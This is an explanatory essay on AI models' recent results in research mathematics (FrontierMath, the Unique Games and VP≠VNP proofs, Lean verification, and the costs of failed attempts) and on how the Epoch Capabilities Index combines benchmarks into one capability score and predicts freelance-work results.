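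Epoch AI built a harder test called FrontierMath, which its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes as 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. The 43 most difficult problems form a group called Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems then in this group, or 31%, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's announcement of its next model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98%, which would be 40 of the 41 problems now private. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that Astra has also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

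Some of this rise may come from repairs to the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original 50. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. But Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which doesn't have that access, so the access can't be the main reason models do well.

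A script grades FrontierMath, so every problem needs a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. A model can sometimes find the answer without knowing why it is right, by working out small cases on a computer and extending the pattern. This can fail, because a pattern in small cases may not continue. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces for one to five points, but 31 for six. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post about OpenAI's early model o3-mini, points out that the model scored 32% on FrontierMath with tools but was worse at contest proofs than the post's writer had been in ninth grade.

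In the First Proof challenge, 11 research mathematicians asked for complete proofs of ten results from their own research. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI estimated that an internal model had solved at least five, with limited human supervision. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models.

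In May, another internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

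### What a new proof settles

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could leak. An obscure problem might already have a solution in some forgotten paper, but that's unlikely for one that specialists have worked on for decades.

The human baseline for an unsolved problem is everyone who has tried to solve it. For a famous problem, these are experts who chose to work on it, took as long as they liked and badly wanted to succeed. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem that an OpenAI model then solved in August. The baseline is much weaker for problems that few people have attempted. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, and many attracted little attention and turned out to be easy.

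A computer can also do the grading if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. This Lean proof establishes that any whole number added to itself is even:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the claim that, for every n, there is some k for which n + n = 2k. The second line is the proof, which takes k to be n and uses a built-in routine to confirm the arithmetic. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a persuasive but wrong argument fails. Someone still has to check that the first line is the right claim, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

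Few people would want to read the rest. The proof about unit distances takes 18 pages in ordinary writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof took 17.4 million lines.

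### The Unique Games Conjecture

Imagine giving everyone in a large company a coloured shirt. Some pairs of colleagues have a rule that matches up their colours. For example, if Ana wears red then Ben must wear blue, and if Ana wears green then Ben must wear red. If it's possible to obey every rule, finding the right colours is easy. You give Ana a colour, follow the rules from person to person, and start again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. This method fails if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because you don't know which ones.

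In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell cases in which 99% of the rules can be obeyed from those in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would give fast methods for thousands of others that most researchers believe have none. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture. The proof also settles a question about splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

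The proof passed Lean, but hardly anyone understood it at first. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, calls the paper "horribly written" and says its citations are often irrelevant. But she also says that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code" (a code is a way of encoding information so that errors can be detected). Her judgement is strong evidence of originality because she had every reason to look for a familiar idea.

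Other specialists were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours in September that OpenAI had a proof. He and two doctoral students quickly posted a 95-page paper proving a related but weaker result. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) describes that result as the product of seven years' work on such questions.

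### VP ≠ VNP

The next result is about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. If a grid of numbers has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows and columns, both are sums of more than two billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that lets a computer calculate it in a few thousand steps. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly twice as long each time a row and a column are added.

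Since the late 1970s, researchers had conjectured that no efficient method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers. This is the usual form of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The best known method takes far more steps than the minimum they proved.

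Both proofs come with Lean versions. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the companies released them about four hours apart, and that they share some ideas but differ at key points. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, while Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the more famous P versus NP problem would still need new methods. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that both proofs combine a difficult new compression step with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". So the models seem to have found a new way to make an old idea work, as human mathematicians often do.

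A day later, OpenAI released a result about how fast two matrices (grids of numbers) can be multiplied. The standard method takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns, and many computer scientists were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, which a model that could only repeat expert opinion would not have found. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had expected any proof that the exponent is above 2 to be nearly as hard as resolving P versus NP.

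### Counting the failures

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that attempts on other major problems had failed. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that is true and each failure also cost $2,000, OpenAI spent about $100,000 per solution.

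OpenAI disclosed more in October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published 372 sets of results, or roughly one for every 11 problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 more. The results verified in Lean are much more reliable than the rest.

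Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a full count for a smaller test of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, which Bloom picked as important and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Epoch spent over $220,000 altogether, or more than $44,000 per problem solved.

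Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at those five problems and in none of its 172 attempts at the others. So its average success rate would be a poor guide to its chances on any particular problem, and retrying the problems it failed to solve may not help much.

The 3% score probably understates what Astra can do. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August, after AI companies and hobbyists had solved some of the others. Problems that suited existing models were therefore less likely to be left, as with the filter in Humanity's Last Exam. The model also had to write everything in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the proof.

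How much the failures matter depends on the claim. One valid proof that VP ≠ VNP is enough to show that a system can produce such a proof, because nobody finds one by lucky guessing. But a mathematician deciding whether to pay for an attempt at a particular problem needs to know the success rate. People's failures also mostly go unreported, and people also take longer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription service.

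### Earlier work and old techniques

Lean can't measure how much of a proof came from people. Another OpenAI result from October establishes that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it. This doesn't make the proof unimpressive, since all mathematicians build on other people's work, but a reader who sees only the announcement may overestimate how much the model did by itself.

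AI's contribution was narrower in a recent race to find elliptic curves of high rank. Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A geometric construction turns this solution into another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating it gives infinitely many more. A curve's rank is the number of independent solutions of this kind needed to generate the rest, which is one for this curve. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches found curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), an article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Nobody has settled the deeper question of whether ranks have a limit.

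### From mathematics to general intelligence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics, where the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came only 15 months after the olympiad medal.

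GPT-6 Astra can also write software and learn unfamiliar games, so its success in mathematics is harder to dismiss as narrow than that of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but was useful for little else. Mathematicians are also finding such models useful. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

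A better reason for caution is that mathematics gives unusually clear feedback. A model can write a proof, have Lean check it and try again, millions of times. Nobody can train a model that way on whether a business plan was wise, and models were weaker on METR's tasks that required judgment. Strength in mathematics doesn't fully carry over even to programming, where tests also give quick feedback. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

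The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The proofs support Patel's prediction about AI research better than his prediction about every field. AI researchers can often measure within hours or days whether a change made a model better, so they get some of the quick feedback that helped in mathematics. A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted, and may never find out what a better one would have achieved.

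## The Epoch Capabilities Index: combining many benchmarks into one number

Companies and researchers have tested the same models on dozens of benchmarks, and the models that are good at mathematics are usually good at other things too. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into a single "general capability" scale.

Combining benchmarks should also reduce the effect of their individual faults. If leaked answers raise a model's score on one test and overly strict grading lowers it on another, the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel if they all shift the score in the same direction, as they might if a company trained its model on practice questions for every well-known benchmark.

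### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category almost as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same category.

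Psychologists see a similar pattern in people and call the common part the *g* factor, or general intelligence. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Researchers who applied it to language models in 2023 got conflicting results. Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard that had a handful of tests, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the differences in scores. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

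The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a sign that the studies didn't meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and models may need a different one. With only a few similar tests, a single factor will almost certainly dominate.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023, and included only models with at least eight scores. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That sum captured about half of the variation, and all the main weights were positive, so doing better on any of those benchmarks raised a model's total. But Epoch filled in the many missing scores from the five most similar models,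 which may have made the results look more consistent than they were.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Missing scores are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rank models over several years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. A simple average would penalize models that had taken mostly hard tests. The paper, which Google DeepMind funded, instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, using the formula

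expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score rises as C increases.

Suppose there are two bookkeeping tests, one easy and one hard, and neither is multiple choice. An old model took only the easy test and got 73%. A new model took only the hard one and got 27%. These two scores alone can't show which model is better, but a third model took both tests and got 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives

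C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

If the slope is 0.1 for both tests, a score of 73% means that a model is 10 points above the test's difficulty, and 88% means it is 20 points above. Scores of 27% and 12% mean it is 10 and 20 points below. Now set the difficulty of the easy test at 130:

- The old model is 10 points above the easy test, at 140.
- The third model is 20 points above the easy test, at 150.
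- The hard test is 20 points above the third model, at 170.
- The new model is 10 points below the hard test, at 160.

So the new model is 20 points ahead of the old one, despite its much lower score. The formula predicts that the new model would get 95% on the easy test and that the old model would get 5% on the hard one.

This comparison depends entirely on the third model. If that model had been trained specifically for the hard test and scored 27% on it, the hard test's difficulty would be estimated at 160 and the new model's capability at 150, halving the new model's lead. The real index uses many overlapping results, so one unusual score affects it less. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about the model's capability.

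The slopes also differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 in Epoch's example, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model would need to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A single number for each model fits the data fairly well. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% when they included every benchmark with more than 25 scores. These tests have something in common that makes most of the scores predictable, though it needn't be a general ability.

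### Age, size and training

Models from 2026 beat models from 2023 at almost everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that this raises the correlation between benchmarks whose results span many years, even when current models do well on one and badly on the other. Similarly, children's foot size correlates with their reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better.

A difference in size can have the same effect. Here are some invented scores for four models:

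| Model | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|
| First small model | 30% | 50% |
| Second small model | 40% | 40% |
| First large model | 60% | 80% |
| Second large model | 70% | 70% |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and language is 0.8. But when two models are the same size, the one better at mathematics is worse at language. A factor analysis of this table would produce a strong general factor that only measured size.

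Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that earlier analyses of real models had this problem. Psychologists' factor models contain only hidden abilities and test scores, with no term for size, because people don't differ in size the way models do. When these factor models are applied to language models, the "abilities" they produce mostly reflect the number of parameters. In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size affects a model's abilities, and the abilities affect its scores, which also contain measurement error.

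When Kearns fitted this model to Open LLM Leaderboard results, the dominant factor disappeared. The model did better than ordinary factor analysis on measures of fit that penalize complexity. It also did better than an existing method, which treats principal components as abilities, at predicting scores on tasks left out of the fitting.

These results weaken the comparison with human intelligence, but larger models may still have a general advantage. If making a model bigger improves it at nearly everything, its size is a useful guide to what it can do. But size doesn't seem to fully explain the general factor. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the two, so size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

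Better training methods have also raised scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, and that they would have gained about 0.3 without any increase in training computation. The second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. In later data, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

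### One ability or many

Epoch's analysis of principal components describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tests, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The difference matters for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do, such as keeping the books of a shop with an unusual filing system. A model with a much higher index score should be better at these tasks in the deep world, but might not be in the contingent one.

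The variation left over after the first component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, that was associated with good results on computer use and long tasks but poor results on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. That work apparently hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

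This kind of specialization has continued. In an analysis of GPT-6 Astra, Lee gives it 166 on the overall index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on a separate mathematics index, but it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on the software engineering index, so a software company that chose between them by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for programming.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't been trained on, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

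A theory of how abilities relate to each other would make the correlations easier to interpret. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends setting out such a theory before building any benchmark. A nomological network is a set of expected relationships between abilities and test results, and on this view an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in the network. In one widely used theory of human abilities, narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence belong to broad abilities such as reasoning, and these broad abilities correlate with one another because of *g*.

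Such a network leads to predictions that can turn out to be wrong. For example, scores on number sequences should correlate more strongly with scores on logic puzzles than with scores on a quiz about capital cities. If they don't, the sequences may be measuring something other than reasoning. Epoch's correlations are higher within categories (0.79) than between them (0.68), as expected, but not by much.

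Freiesleben considers a stricter rival account of validity, which requires the ability to exist inside the model and cause its scores. That is hard to establish for something as broad as reasoning. A looser rival requires only that the evidence support a particular use of the score, which leaves open what the ability is. A network avoids both problems, and it's easier to test on models than on people, because one model can take hundreds of tests. But Freiesleben would start the network from the theory of human abilities, and concedes that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models.

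### Whether an index has to be complete

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues object to general benchmarks, arguing that no finite set of tasks can stand for general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. However many rooms the museum has, it holds only what someone chose to put in it and leaves out most of the world.

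An opinion poll can represent a whole country with a thousand people because pollsters can draw their sample from a known population. Benchmarks can't be sampled this way, because nobody has a list of all possible tasks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which are sensible criteria but don't produce a random sample. Ho and colleagues think their own collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same.

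The formula also makes it hard to detect a missing ability from the index. If Epoch added a test on which every model scored near zero, as they all did on ARC-AGI-3 at first, the formula would give it a very high difficulty and hardly change any model's C. This would happen whether the test was a harder version of what models can already do or required an ability they lacked.

A better defence is that an index only needs to make useful predictions. Lenders use credit scores because they help predict who will repay a loan, whether or not the scores measure a general financial ability. An index of benchmarks could be useful to employers in the same way if it predicted how well models do work that its benchmarks don't cover.

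Ho and colleagues tested something close to this with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models to find a formula connecting index scores to time horizons and kept the rest to check it. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each had results for at most 13 of the models. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, between METR's two estimates of 2.3 and 3.6 hours.

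This shows that two ways of summarizing test results agree, which is useful but unsurprising when newer models do better on both. METR's tasks are also as tidy as those in most benchmarks, so paid work is a harder test of whether the index predicts anything outside benchmarks.

### Predicting results on paid work

In November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the index, five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the two models looks much larger on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, nearly twice Astra's share of about 21%.

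The two results are compatible. Under the formula, a five-point lead raises a score from 21% to 41% on any test with a slope of about 0.2, close to ARC-AGI's. On a test with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the same lead would raise 21% to only about 28%. But nobody could have calculated the Remote Labor Index's slope from this pair alone before seeing both results, so fitting the formula to them afterwards doesn't count as a successful prediction.

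Earlier results allow a slightly better check. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports scores that the benchmark's builders published in July for three models. One is 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, compared with the 15.8% reported elsewhere.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |
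| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

Fitting the formula to the first three models gives a forecast of about 39% for Astra and 62% for Fable 5.2. Both are much too high, though the order is right. Three models less than five points apart are too few to estimate the slope well, and a small error in the slope causes a large error in forecasts 10 or 15 points further up.

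The index values also come from different dates, and Epoch recalculates all of them when it adds results. Lee's figure for Astra was 166, not 169. Using 166 would lower the forecast for Astra from 39% to 26%, close to the actual result. The model didn't change, yet the three-point difference is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead.

GPT-5.5 is one point ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but completed fewer projects on the Remote Labor Index. This disagreement isn't serious, because Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models overlap heavily and the difference on the Remote Labor Index is about five projects out of 240. The two indexes agree on another pair of models. According to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Capabilities Index in October, and Anthropic reported about 21% on the Remote Labor Index for both.

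The five models' release dates match their Remote Labor Index scores at least as well as the Epoch index does, so these results don't establish that the Epoch index is a good guide to freelance work. Ordering the models from oldest to newest gives exactly the order of their Remote Labor Index scores, while the Epoch index reverses the two oldest. A more convincing test would use models released at about the same time, with the same agent software, and check whether those with higher Epoch scores completed more projects. It would need enough models to tell a real relationship from a coincidence.

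The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Astra does at least show that two models with similar index scores can differ greatly in how much work they finish. With 240 projects, a gap of 20 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in which projects the builders chose. The gap could still partly reflect better elicitation, since Anthropic reported the results and probably knows best how to get good work out of its own model.

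### What a point on the index means

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two choices fix every other number. If it had chosen 0 and 100 instead, Fable 5.2 would score 220 and Astra 195. Fable 5.2's lead would be 25 points instead of 5, or 13% of Astra's score instead of 3%. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, because the slopes would shrink to match.

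The spacing between models' scores also depends on an assumption. Epoch says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But the benchmark results mainly establish which models are better, and the formula determines the distances between them. A different curve could give nearly the same ranking with wider gaps at the top. *General capability*, a forum post, compares this to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The steady rise of 14 points a year could therefore look like a speed-up or a slowdown on another reasonable scale.

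Index points are easier to understand when converted into another measure, but how impressive a gain looks depends on the measure. At the recent rate of progress, five points equals about four months of progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, gaining five points on the index would raise its score to about 60% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope, and to about 74% if it has ARC-AGI's.

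None of these conversions gives the score at which a model could do a particular job. In Hong's tests, the two models at the top of the index in November fell short of the standard for an employee. The scale has no maximum, so even a record score doesn't show how far a model is from meeting that standard.
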